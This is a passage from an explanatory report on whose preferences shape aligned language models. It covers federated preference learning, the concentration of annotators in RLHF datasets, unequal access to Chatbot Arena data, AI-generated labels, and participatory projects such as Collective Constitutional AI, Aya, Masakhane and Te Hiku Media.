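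One possible cause is that the server sorts contributors into two types of equal size. With eight contributors of one type and two of the other, it would have to assign three of the eight to the wrong type. The designers also fixed the number of types at two, which suits this dataset but would not suit a consortium with three distinct outlooks.

These effects may be larger in a serious dispute. A model can be both helpful and harmless, so the two groups' preferences are only partly opposed. If one group always preferred the response that the other rejected, no single answer could satisfy both.

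Koo and colleagues varied the number of contributors on each side, but not each contributor's resources. *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) has a similar design, with 40 simulated contributors in four groups. In the unequal version, two groups have 15 members each and the other two have five each. The paper also uses real annotators who supplied different amounts of data, but their preference groups are unknown, so those results can't show which group prevailed.

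As with local steps, no published experiment appears to give federated contributors deliberately unequal amounts of data and then measure whose preferences prevail. Koo and colleagues' set-up would need only a small change to test this, such as having five contributors on each side and giving each helpfulness contributor four times as many comparisons as each contributor on the other side. If everyone made the same number of passes over their data, the theory of local steps predicts a result close to the table's first row, even with equal weights in the average.

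### What personalised models still share

Giving each contributor its own version of the model may not fully avoid the conflict, because the versions usually have a large part in common. In *FedPDPO* (Zhu, Yi and colleagues, 2026), each contributor keeps a private final layer, which turns the model's internal features into words, and a few other private components. All contributors share a low-rank adapter that shapes those features. The server averages their updates to the adapter, weighted by each contributor's share of the data, which again favours the company. The community organisation's private components could correct for some of this, but they might not be able to express distinctions that the shared features had lost. Zhu and colleagues report average accuracy gains of up to 4.8%, which doesn't show whether small contributors gained as much as large ones.

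In *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters*, Jiang and Sarkar (2026) reverse this arrangement by keeping the adapters private and having the contributors jointly train the base model. Training came closer to convergence than with ordinary federated DPO, but each contributor's accuracy was only competitive. Here too, the contributors would have to agree on how to average the part they share.

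Personalisation also depends on having enough data from each contributor. When Koo and colleagues used 100 contributors instead of 10, each had much less data, and FedVPA-GP's helpfulness win rate with the smaller language model fell from 66.5% to 55.2%. FedBiscuit's fell from 48.9% to 42.3%. The test reduced every contributor's data rather than only some contributors' data, but the results suggest that an organisation with few comparisons could end up with a personal version that represents it poorly.

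A model can also serve contributors well even if they did not help train its shared parts. In another test by Koo and colleagues, such contributors supplied some comparisons after training, which the method used only to infer their preferences. Their win rates were 63.2% for helpfulness and 91.2% for harmlessness, just 2 to 3 points below those of contributors who had taken part in training. The newcomers did well because others with similar preferences had already trained the model. Someone with unusual preferences would probably have had lower win rates.

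A model that answers the public raises a more basic difficulty, because most users would belong to none of the three organisations and somebody would have to decide which version they get. The consortium could let users choose or try to infer their preferences from their messages. Koo and colleagues warn that extreme personalisation can reinforce users' harmful biases, so the organisations would still need to agree on limits for every version. They would also have to pick a default. If that were the company's version and few people changed it, most of the public would get the company's answers even though every contributor had its own model.

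## Records of who supplied the feedback

Most contributors in those experiments were simulated, and researchers chose how much data each one had. Records from published datasets and rating platforms show how unequally real people and companies contribute. These records measure only how much each contributor supplied, so influence on the model has to be inferred.

### From 28 annotators to 3,603

Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, published in 2022, contains 169,352 comparisons. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026) notes that 115 people labelled it but 28 of them supplied most of the labels, so those 28 must have averaged at least 3,000 comparisons each. PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset of about the same size, had 28 annotators in all.

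Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, collected a much broader dataset, Community Alignment, in 2025. Its 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose the best of four responses at each turn of a conversation. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, but some did many more, up to 249.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Annotators | Average per annotator | Median per annotator | Labels linked to annotators |
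|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 169,352 | 115 | 1,473 | Unknown | No |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | 18 | 19 | Yes |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | 65 | 67 | Yes |

A conversation in Community Alignment has at most four turns, so the most active annotator supplied fewer than 1,000 comparisons, or about 0.4% of the total. Even 28 annotators that active would have supplied only 12% of the comparisons.

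The effect of the concentration in Anthropic's dataset is hard to measure. With pooled labels, 28 people who agreed with one another would outvote the other 87 wherever the two groups differed. But the public version doesn't link labels to annotators, so outsiders can't remove one person's labels and retrain to see what changes.

A count of annotators can also miss the influence of whoever wrote their guidelines. Zhang and colleagues told their annotators to go by their own opinions, but note that preference data often come from people applying an external rubric.

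A large pool can still be unrepresentative. OpenAssistant, an earlier open dataset in several languages, is mostly in English and Spanish. Zhang and colleagues asked their vendor to recruit annotators who matched the people who use generative AI in each country, but 69% of the Indian annotators were men and 74% were under 35. Annotators over 55 needed help by video call to use the labelling tool, and everyone had to read the instructions in English. After a second round of recruitment, the researchers could select subsets totalling 2,215 people that were roughly balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but they could not balance education.

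An annotator's country may be a weaker guide to their preferences than it seems. In a companion survey, 15,000 people, 3,000 from each of the same five countries, chose among responses to everyday requests, such as how to get over stage fright. Some responses leaned towards tradition and religion, for example, and others towards reason and individual choice. People within each country disagreed a great deal, but the spread of preferences was similar across countries. A dataset could therefore draw equally on all five countries and still miss much of the disagreement within each.

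### Annotators can only choose what somebody offers them

Zhang and colleagues also had 21 language models answer the survey's requests in English. The models' answers reflected a narrow range of values that covered only 41% of the participants. Annotators who choose among answers like these can't express a preference for anything outside that range, however many labels they supply.

To see how much this matters, the researchers took PRISM's prompts, had GPT-4o pick the response closer to a given value, and trained Llama models on those choices. One version of the data used PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 models answering independently. In another, a single model wrote four responses at once and was instructed to represent diverse values. The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO expressed the value more strongly than the original model did, so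 50% means that training had no effect.

| Value that the labels favoured | Original responses | Deliberately varied responses |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 56% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 70% |
| Survival (economic and physical security) | 62% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 63% | 96% |

Within each row, the labels aimed at the same value in both versions. The "annotator" was also as single-minded as any contributor could be, and yet with the original responses it moved the model only a little. (GPT-4o judged the results as well as supplying the labels, so people might see smaller differences, but the gap between the columns is still informative.)

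This is strong evidence that who generates the candidate responses can matter more than who labels them. If the consortium's starting model never produces responses that mention free care nearby, the community organisation could use all 5,000 of its comparisons without teaching the model to mention it.

### Who receives the votes cast on Chatbot Arena

LMSYS launched Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where anyone can submit a prompt, read two anonymous responses and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to rank models by their Bradley–Terry scores. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) reports about 53,000 votes from 19,000 IP addresses in the site's first three months, an average of fewer than three per address.

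The inequality is in who receives the data. Developers that run their own models for Arena see every prompt those models answer. Developers whose models run on someone else's servers often have to rely on public data or request 20% of the data involving their models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. Those two, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8%. The 83 models with downloadable weights received a combined 29.7%, and the 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%.

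Part of the difference comes from how often the site shows each model. On some days, a single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of votes, while the maximum for Reka, a small startup, was 3.3%. Private testing adds to the difference. Singh and colleagues found 27 unreleased Meta models on the site in one month, before the launch of Llama 4. When the researchers submitted three private models of their own instead of one, their share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

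Singh and colleagues also tested how training on Arena data affects a model. They trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, replacing 0%, 30% or 70% of the ordinary training data with Arena data. On 500 prompts taken from Arena, an AI judge preferred the copies' answers to a Llama model's 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time, respectively. Scores on a general knowledge test fell slightly. Arena's users could therefore greatly influence a model if its developer receives their data and chooses to train on them.

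Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and began the study after noticing that the site rarely showed one of its models. Arena disputed many of the findings. It put the share of open models at 40.9% and said the study had left out models such as Llama. But Singh and colleagues' two figures for open models add up to 38.6%, so the two sides hardly differ on this point. Arena also said that every developer may test as many models as the site has room for, that large companies submit more because they build more, and that showing the best models more often improves the site for users. This may be a fair defence of the policy, but it doesn't show that developers have equal access to the data.

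Arena's criticism of the training experiment is stronger, because the experiment used fixed prompts and no human votes. Scores on those prompts correlate closely with Arena's rankings, but a correlation across existing models doesn't guarantee that training on Arena data would raise a model's rank by a similar amount.

Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, the site now keeps a public list of retired models and marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. The policy explicitly lets every developer test several private models but sets no fixed limit, although Singh and colleagues had suggested one, such as three at a time. Arena still gives developers conversation data from these tests, so a developer with more models to test will still get more data. Up to 80% of votes may involve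 an unreleased model.

The votes have also become commercially valuable. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue.

A developer can win votes on Arena with a model it does not release to the public. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that Arena described as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the downloadable version as a separate entry.

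### One ranking for users who disagree

Even if every developer had the same data, a single ranking could still fail to reflect the preferences of a large minority of voters. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 60% of users rank six models a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. Arena's formula puts a, b and c on top, so if users try only the top three, 40% of them see only the three models they like least.

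Haghtalab and colleagues then describe a second population where everyone's favourite is a, b or c, so the same top three suits them all. This population splits the same way as the first on every pair of models, so, as in Kim and colleagues' examples, the pairwise totals don't distinguish the two populations.

Their standard for a fair ranking is local stability. For every $k$, it compares the set of top $k$ models, $W_k$, with each model $a$ outside it:

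$$\max_{a \notin W_k} \Pr[\,\text{a user prefers } a \text{ to every model in } W_k\,] \le \frac{1}{k}$$

With a top three, the limit is a third of users. In the first population, 40% prefer f to all of a, b and c, so the ranking fails, and moving f into the top three would fix it. Unlike Arena's formula, which counts votes, this standard counts users, so someone who votes 200 times counts the same as someone who votes once.

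The proposed algorithm has a weak guarantee. For a set of $k$ models, it limits the share of users who prefer some model outside the set to about $16/k$. That limit is above 100% for a top ten, so it guarantees nothing, and it is 80% for a top 20. The algorithm did better than its guarantee in tests partly based on Arena data, where the standard ranking sometimes violated local stability. It also needs more votes from each user as the list gets longer, so the three votes per address in Arena's early records would probably not be enough.

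### When different annotators change a ranking

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) measured how much preference labels depend on who is hired to give them. The main dataset, MultiPref, has 10,461 comparisons of responses from six models, each judged by two crowdworkers and two experts. Jha focused on the 2,885 comparisons where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts. The two pools gave different labels on 23.6% of these and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. In a second dataset, where the pools were the benchmark's creators and outside experts, they chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time.

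Yet in both datasets, switching pools left the ranking of the six models unchanged. Most of the reversals cancelled out, and the remaining shift in each model's win rate was typically about 2 points. That is enough to swap two models with similar scores. Jha estimated how likely a switch would be to change at least one model's position if more models shared the same range of scores:

| Models in the ranking | Chance that at least one changes position |
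|---|---|
| 6 | 28% |
| 10 | 86% |
| 20 | 99.97% |

The estimates assume evenly spaced models and rely on shifts measured in only six of them. But real leaderboards tend to have clusters of similar models, which would make changes more likely.

Reward models learn from individual labels, so reversals could affect them even when a ranking stays the same. Jha expects this but did not test it. Suppose the company in the consortium replaced its crowdworkers with doctors and still supplied 80,000 comparisons. If the 9.2% rate carried over, more than 7,000 labels would reverse, but the company's recorded volume would not change.

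### How compute becomes annotation volume

Instead of hiring annotators, a contributor can write down the principles it wants the shared model to follow and have another language model use them to label as many pairs as the contributor can pay for. GPT-4 already supplies the preference labels in UltraFeedback, a public dataset.

In the PRISM experiment described above, Zhang and colleagues used this method by having GPT-4o choose responses according to written definitions of opposing values. In a test on 120 hand-labelled comparisons, GPT-4o identified the more secular-rational response 85.8% of the time. No annotator had to hold the value in question, and the researchers could produce labels for either side from the same definitions.

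These labels are quick to produce. On a single workstation, Jha's AI judges took 49 to 122 minutes to make 2,500 comparisons, reading each pair in both orders. At that speed, the community organisation could produce 90,000 labels in 29 to 73 hours, which would raise its share of the consortium's data from 5% to 50%.

Suppose, as in the first pooling example, that the company's annotators always pick response A and everyone else's always pick B. If 85.8% of the AI labels favoured B, B's pooled probability would rise from 20% to 51%. The community organisation would have overturned the company's majority within a few days, without asking its members anything new.

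Small contributors may not gain from this, because the company could do the same and probably has more machines. If both kept adding AI labels, each contributor's share of the labels would come to reflect its share of the compute, and the original human judgments would have little influence. A consortium that weights contributors by volume should therefore decide in advance whether AI labels count towards that volume.

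Poor label quality only partly limits this strategy. Jha's three judges reversed their verdicts on 24% to 45% of items when the two responses swapped places. Changing only one judge's answer format changed its verdict on more than half of the items. A contributor can compensate for random errors by producing more labels, but not for a consistent bias. All three judges agreed with crowdworkers more than with experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points. A judge's developer can therefore influence the shared model without appearing among the contributors.

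Compute can multiply human votes too. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, the site has also ranked models using reward models built from millions of its users' preferences since July 2026. These reward models can score new answers that no user has voted on.

### What outsiders can't check

To judge how much human annotators could have influenced a model, an outsider would need to know how many labels came from people and how many from AI, who wrote the instructions for both, and how training weighted them. Jha's three judges, two Qwen models and one of Google's Gemma models, leaned towards crowdworkers, possibly because their developers had trained them on crowdworkers' labels. Jha had no information about where any of the models' alignment data came from, so this explanation remains untested.

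LMSYS had already noted in 2023 that Meta spent an estimated $8 million on human preference data for Llama 2 and that the dataset wasn't available.

Some public datasets also lack the details that an audit needs. HelpSteer2, for example, contains combined scores but no annotator identities. PRISM identifies its annotators, but only one person rated each conversation, so it can't show whether two people would have judged the same responses differently. Community Alignment is better for this comparison because it has at least ten annotators on each of 2,582 prompts.

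Without such details, a developer's claim that its model reflects feedback from thousands of people is almost impossible to assess. A small group could have supplied most of the labels, as in Anthropic's dataset, or AI labels could have outnumbered the human ones. Singh and colleagues think developers probably use the Arena data they receive, but can't confirm it. Arena has released the full history of its published leaderboards, which shows how the rankings changed but not which developers trained on the votes.

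## Participatory projects: what public input changed

Some organisations that invited the public to help shape a model have published reports on how they did it. These reports cover decisions that label counts don't show, such as who set the questions and who could reject the answers.

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained a model on principles that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on. The team came from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how a similar number of people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive questions. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) describes how volunteers wrote prompts and answers in 65 languages for Aya, a project led by the research lab of the AI company Cohere.

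The other two projects show what contributors can do when they control data that few others have, though neither project aligned a chatbot. Masakhane, a volunteer network described in *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020), builds translation models for African languages. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, built speech recognition from recordings that it withholds from large companies. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) uses both as case studies.

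| Project | Who chose participants and agenda | Who supplied money or compute | Who turned input into data or rules | Who could refuse the result | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | The research team | Anthropic trained the models | The research team | Anthropic | Lower bias scores, more refusals on political questions |
| OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI staff and a language model | OpenAI's internal review | Some of the company's written rules |
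| Aya | Anyone fluent could join; organisers set the tasks | Cohere's lab; volunteers worked unpaid | Volunteers | Volunteers, until they submitted their work | New training data in 65 languages |
| Masakhane | Anyone could join; participants voted on agendas | Volunteers, using Google's Colab service | Participants | Participants, until publication | Translation benchmarks for over 30 languages |
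| Te Hiku | Te Hiku | Public funding and a treaty claim | Te Hiku and Māori volunteers | Te Hiku, through its licence | Māori speech recognition |

### From 1,002 people to one constitution

Constitutional AI trains a model on labels that an AI produces by following a written list of principles, called a constitution. Huang and colleagues let the public propose the principles but made important choices themselves at every stage.

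The team first had a survey company recruit a sample of 1,002 adults that matched the US population in age, gender, income and region, though the company's tools could not balance it by race. The team also screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

Participants then used a website called Polis to vote on short statements about how an AI should behave, and could add their own after voting on 30. The team wrote the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Huang and colleagues think starting with these 21 made little difference, since only the earliest voters were especially likely to see them. But the team had included them to show participants what a suitable statement looked like, and in pilots without them people had often proposed things outside the project's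 scope.

The team then moderated the 1,127 statements that participants had submitted, and kept 275. It removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything it considered irrelevant, such as the proposal that the AI should report illegal activity. Removing that proposal was reasonable for a training exercise, because the model had no means of reporting anything. But it also meant that participants never settled whether they wanted an AI to report illegal activity.

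To choose among the remaining statements, the team used a score called group-aware consensus. Polis sorted participants into two groups by their voting patterns. A statement's score is the product of the groups' rates of agreement:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

The team accepted statements that scored at least 0.723. If 95% of one group agreed with a statement, at least 76% of the other had to agree. The team chose this cutoff so that the public constitution would have as many distinct ideas as Anthropic's, which had 95, partly to reduce the risk that training would fail. More than half of the 275 statements scored too low.

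The formula does not include a group's size, which gives a minority unusually strong protection. The published chart shows groups of 708 and 386 people. If everyone in the larger group and nobody in the smaller one agreed with a statement, it would have about 65% support but a score of zero. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) therefore isn't quite right to describe the process as a kind of majority rule.

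The rule's weakness is that a group can block a principle but can't get one adopted over the other group's objection. Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024) note in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* that the process dropped contested questions, such as whether the AI should put the individual or the collective good first. When such a question comes up, the model's behaviour depends on the rest of its training, which Anthropic controlled. Under the same rule, the community organisation in the consortium could block a principle that the model should always send users to a doctor, but it could not get a principle about mentioning free care adopted if the company's annotators objected.

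The team then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." Merging stopped an idea from gaining weight because many people had submitted it separately. But the team gave no extra weight to principles that participants supported more strongly, and it left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

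The team trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one based on public input and the other written by Anthropic. Both used the same human feedback on helpfulness and the same prompts for harmlessness, so participants could influence only part of the alignment training. They also had no say in whether Anthropic would release the resulting model. Each participant had an equal vote, but the team kept almost all the decision rights.

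### What the public's principles did to the model

Because everything else stayed the same, the experiment gives unusually good evidence about the effect of public input. About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public constitution put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid.

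The public model had lower bias scores than the model trained on Anthropic's constitution in all nine categories of a standard test. The difference was comparatively large for disability, which suggests that the public's request on that subject had an effect. Scores for general knowledge and mathematics differed by less than half a point.

Human raters found the two models about equally helpful. On harmlessness, they slightly favoured the model trained on Anthropic's constitution, by 22 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons. This difference was only just statistically significant. Huang and colleagues describe the models as equivalent on harmlessness, which fairly describes the size of the gap.

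In a test of how closely each model's answers matched Americans' political opinions, the public model scored 2 to 3 percentage points lower for every group, from very conservative to very liberal, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often. Participants had asked for impartiality, so this may be exactly what they wanted. It would be a failure by an alignment score based on opinion surveys, because such scores rest on the assumption that people want a model to share their views.

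The public model answered factual questions more readily. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

The experiment did not measure how closely the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) pointed out that nobody had yet investigated whether such models follow any particular principle. Hired workers compared the models, and Huang and colleagues do not report asking the original participants which model they preferred.

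The comparison also combines the effects of the participants' votes and the team's editing. Someone could separate these effects by giving the same votes to several independent teams, training a model on each team's constitution, and comparing the results. The votes are public, so this would need no new participants. If the models differed a lot, the people who edit public input would have more influence than the project's description suggests.

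### OpenAI's public input and internal review

OpenAI's first step, *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), offered outside teams ten $100,000 grants from its nonprofit for experiments in deciding what rules AI systems should follow "within the bounds defined by the law." SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that applicants had to address questions from a list and that the grants covered only model behaviour. Nearly 1,000 teams applied, and a committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts chose ten.

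OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes several problems that teams had in gathering public input. Many found that opinions changed often, even from one day to the next. Some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI than others. A team from the Philippine news site Rappler had trouble transcribing discussions because speech recognition worked poorly in Tagalog and other local languages. People who speak a language that AI handles badly can therefore find it harder to help decide how AI should behave.

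In one of the ten projects, every session included a small group who thought it was always wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions, and majority voting kept producing results they strongly opposed. The project's process for finding common ground did better at bridging party divisions. Each of its guidelines for US participants, including those on vaccine information, had more than 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents. The report announced a new team to build public input into OpenAI's systems, but did not report that any of the ten projects had changed a model.

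The 2025 project dealt more directly with OpenAI's own rules for how its models should behave, which the company publishes in a document called the Model Spec. Each participant read 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected, ranked four responses to each, and explained their choices, but did not review the Model Spec itself. OpenAI wrote three of the four responses with a model's help to represent different realistic opinions, so participants had more real choice than annotators usually get.

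OpenAI then had a language model rank the same responses by applying the Model Spec, and its rankings matched participants' about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure is weaker support for the Model Spec than it may seem, because developers had trained the ranking model on human preference data. OpenAI acknowledges that this training probably influenced how the model interpreted the rules, so it might account for some of the agreement.

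Researchers and another model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI reviewed internally. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. The reviewers considered risks that couldn't be seen in the rankings, such as whether a more permissive rule would allow mass manipulation. They were less likely to accept changes to the highest-level rules. Nobody asked participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant.

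Public input changed some of the written rules. But the report doesn't test whether those changes affected any model's answers, and it covers only widely shared preferences. Where people disagreed, the company's existing rules stayed in place. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as a continuing investment.

### Volunteers who write the data themselves

Aya gave contributors a more direct role by having them write and correct prompts and answers, so they were not limited to what a model had already produced. For example, the volunteer who coordinated work in Telugu made sure the dataset included as many poems as possible in the Sathakam, a traditional form that chatbots barely understood.

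The project attracted 2,997 registered users in 119 countries, though *Aya Model* (2024) gives the number of countries as 110. Contributions did not follow the distribution of wealth. African languages made up 14 of the 101 on the original list but received 27.4% of contributions. Although 42 of the listed languages were European, all regions outside Asia and Africa, including Europe and Latin America, supplied only 13.8% of contributions.

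Contributions were very uneven within languages. For some languages, one or two people wrote most of the data, so a single volunteer's interests could determine what the model learned about a whole culture. Material conditions also affected who could take part. Power cuts interrupted volunteers' meetings, and a group of 35 people working on Burmese withdrew when civil war broke out in Myanmar.

Wolof, a West African language, shows the limits of the volunteers' influence. The organisers started with the 101 languages supported by an existing model, mT5. Wolof wasn't among them, but volunteers contributed enough to get it into the dataset. The developers then had to leave it out when they trained the Aya model, probably because the starting model did not support it. Volunteers also disputed the organisers' views on which varieties were languages and which were dialects. The dataset ended up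 with dialect tags, but it has no examples of several widely spoken Malay dialects.

Masakhane's participants had more control over the project itself. *Masakhane* (2020) dates the network's founding to a machine learning event in Africa in 2019. Within about a year it had more than 400 participants from at least 20 countries. They could join without qualifications, move between roles and vote on meeting agendas. In 2018, only five of the 2,695 affiliations listed at the main language technology conferences were African, so the network was also training researchers whom the field had largely excluded. In a survey, 86.5% of respondents said it had helped them find mentors or collaborators, although the respondents were probably just 37 volunteers.

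Both projects released their work for anyone to use. Aya's licence explicitly allows commercial use, so a company that contributed nothing can train on the data without owing the volunteers anything. Birhane and colleagues worry that companies with more data and compute could turn Masakhane's results into products, and even come to be seen as the authorities on African language technology, while the speakers gained little. Masakhane's participants had the right to make decisions about the research, but they gave up control of its use when they published it.

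### Unpaid work, legitimacy and the organisers' replies

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Sloane and colleagues warn against "participation-washing", which presents ordinary data collection or consultation as a transfer of power. They distinguish three kinds of participation. In participation as work, people supply data or labour. In participation as consultation, they give opinions on somebody else's plan. Participation as justice requires a lasting relationship in which people help decide what to build and whether to build it.

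Suresh and colleagues apply similar distinctions to language models. They classify most human feedback as consultation, because workers can do little except rank responses. They rate Collective Constitutional AI and the projects funded by OpenAI somewhat higher, because participants could discuss or propose rules. Participants still had little say over what the model was for, what other data it used or whether it was released.

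They also argue that this limit is partly inherent in general-purpose models. A teacher is much better at judging the risks of a tutoring program in a particular classroom than at judging whether an AI should generally value respect above clarity. Large companies also have little reason to share control, and partnering with advocacy groups exposes them to public criticism.

The oldest objection is that participation can make an unequal arrangement look legitimate. Birhane and colleagues compare it with British colonial rule in the 1920s, which governed through local chiefs and claimed their authority for itself. They argue that exercises run by private companies can't replace democratic politics, where the public has a right to hold decision-makers to account. (Six of the seven researchers worked at Google or DeepMind, so this criticism also came from inside the industry.)

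The organisers accept much of this. Huang and colleagues state that their method doesn't cover companies' governance decisions, and they worry that it could distract from them. OpenAI lists legitimacy as an unresolved problem, because people may find it hard to understand a process with so many automated steps. On unpaid work, Singh, Vargus and colleagues reply that Aya's volunteers wanted recognition for their languages rather than money. That answers the charge that the organisers misled the volunteers, but it doesn't settle whether the exchange was fair, because people can volunteer gladly and still receive much less than their work is worth to others.

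The organisers' best reply is that the input had effects. The public's emphasis on impartiality and disability appeared in the constitution and apparently in the model's behaviour, and OpenAI rewrote some rules. As Suresh and colleagues themselves note, voters in a democracy don't usually set the agenda or know that their side will win, so it would be unreasonable to dismiss participation for lacking such guarantees. But voters can remove a government that ignores them, and participants had no similar power over Anthropic or OpenAI. The evidence supports the claim that the public had a real but limited influence on model behaviour, but gives much weaker support to the claim that power shifted to the public.

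Even the evidence that public input had influence comes mostly from the organisers' own reports. The organisers chose what to measure, and some of their published figures contain small errors. The paper on Collective Constitutional AI, for instance, gives an average of 34 votes per participant, but 38,252 votes from 1,002 people is about 38 each. Failed projects are also less likely to produce a report, which is why Sloane and colleagues call for a shared database of failures.

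Suresh and colleagues propose moving participation to models built for a particular field. Patient groups, for example, could pool recordings of different dialects, train a shared medical transcription model and decide which harms to test for. Each clinic and its patients would then decide whether to use it. This is a promising plan for a consortium like the one in the running example, but the case studies are hypothetical, and someone would still have to pay for the shared model.

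### What small contributors can withhold

If one of the 1,002 participants in Anthropic's project had refused to vote, the survey company could have found someone else. Te Hiku was much harder to replace. It first asked Māori elders for their support and recorded their voices, then ran a public campaign. In ten days, more than 2,500 people signed up and supplied over 300 hours of speech, or about seven minutes each, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. No single speaker had any bargaining power, but Te Hiku did because it held all the recordings.

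Te Hiku protects the data with a Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori word for guardianship. The licence allows uses only for the benefit of Māori people. *How Indigenous Communities Protecting Data* (2024) reports that the terms for Te Hiku's speech tools also ban using them for surveillance, tracking or building Māori language datasets. Without that last condition, a company could use the tools to create a substitute for the data it couldn't get. ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, says the licence covers all of Te Hiku's outside partnerships.

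Refusal worked partly because Te Hiku could afford to build the technology itself. In *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (2022), Keoni Mahelona of Te Hiku explains that large technology companies had not yet seen a business opportunity in the language, and lists $15 million in funding. Mahelona also notes that a claim under New Zealand's founding treaty to a share of the 4G radio spectrum had paid for the speech recognition research. Te Hiku's leverage came from the scarcity of the language, but it also depended on money, legal rights and technical skill. A community that withheld its data without these might end up with no speech recognition.

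*Future-proofing te reo with data science* (Cleary, 2024) repeats a report that the system was 92% accurate and outperformed large companies' attempts. That comparison also shows that companies could try without Te Hiku's recordings, so withholding data can make a competitor's product worse but can't always prevent it. Te Hiku's page on the licence, *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License*, links to its evaluation of OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper, which it calls "another case study in Colonisation".

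A licence protects the people who made the recordings only to the extent that the organisation holding it represents them. Birhane and colleagues caution that the word "community" can hide differences in power.

Māori technologists still argue for keeping control of their data. At a summit in November 2026, Amber Craig warned that giving data to companies that "don't care about us" would drain value from Māori communities (Hill, 2026, *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*). *Māori-Led AI* (Tukaki, 2026) describes a new partnership that aims to build AI around tikanga, or Māori customary practice. Te Hiku is also trying to make its approach affordable for others. Its government-funded project, Papa Reo, is building a platform on which smaller Indigenous communities can develop speech tools and keep their own data. The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak*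 describes Papa Reo as a seven-year programme.

Ubuntu-AI, one of the ten projects OpenAI funded, proposed a collection of African artists' work that companies could license, with payments to the artists. Suresh and colleagues count it among the few projects that came close to real collaboration, although it was still exploratory.

The community organisation in the running example has less to withhold than Te Hiku. The company could hire people or use a language model to produce another 5,000 comparisons, but it would find it harder to replace the members' knowledge of which local clinics are free and which advice people there can follow. It also couldn't honestly claim the community's approval if the organisation refused to take part. That approval may matter more to the company than the comparisons, particularly if the model will advise the public on health.

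The organisation would need to negotiate before contributing anything. It could ask for the right to approve the final rules, test the model before release, and withdraw its name if the company ignored the results. Once its comparisons were in a public dataset or a trained model, it could withhold little except its continued support.

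## Consortia: who pays, who votes and who decides

Organisations that build AI together usually write down their terms, including who has formal decision rights, in a charter, a membership agreement or a grant contract. Budgets and technical reports show who supplied the money, compute and staff.

Some consortia only set standards or build tests for models that their members train separately. Others pool compute and data to pretrain a base model, which can continue a text but is not yet aligned. Members' preferences would conflict most directly when aligning a model together, but very few consortia do this.

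### Five consortia

BigScience began in January 2021 and produced BLOOM, a multilingual language model with 176 billion parameters. Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues explain in *BigScience* (2022) that the project started as a request for time on a French public supercomputer. Participants, mostly volunteers, worked in 30 groups. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, also had 12 to 45 people working on BigScience full time, according to *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with developers from 14 open model projects.

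OpenEuroLLM is a European project that started in February 2025. Slator's *OpenEuroLLM, an ‘Open, Compliant, Diverse’ Series of Foundation Models* lists 11 universities, five companies and four supercomputing centres as partners, and ITPro's *European AI alliance looks to take on Silicon Valley* gives a budget of €37.4 million. Hajič (2025), in *OpenEuroLLM*, indicates that the EU pays only part of the cost. In December 2025 the project also received more than 10 million GPU hours on four European supercomputers, according to OpenEuroLLM (2025). (A GPU hour is one hour's use of one AI chip.) The project released its first official model a year later.

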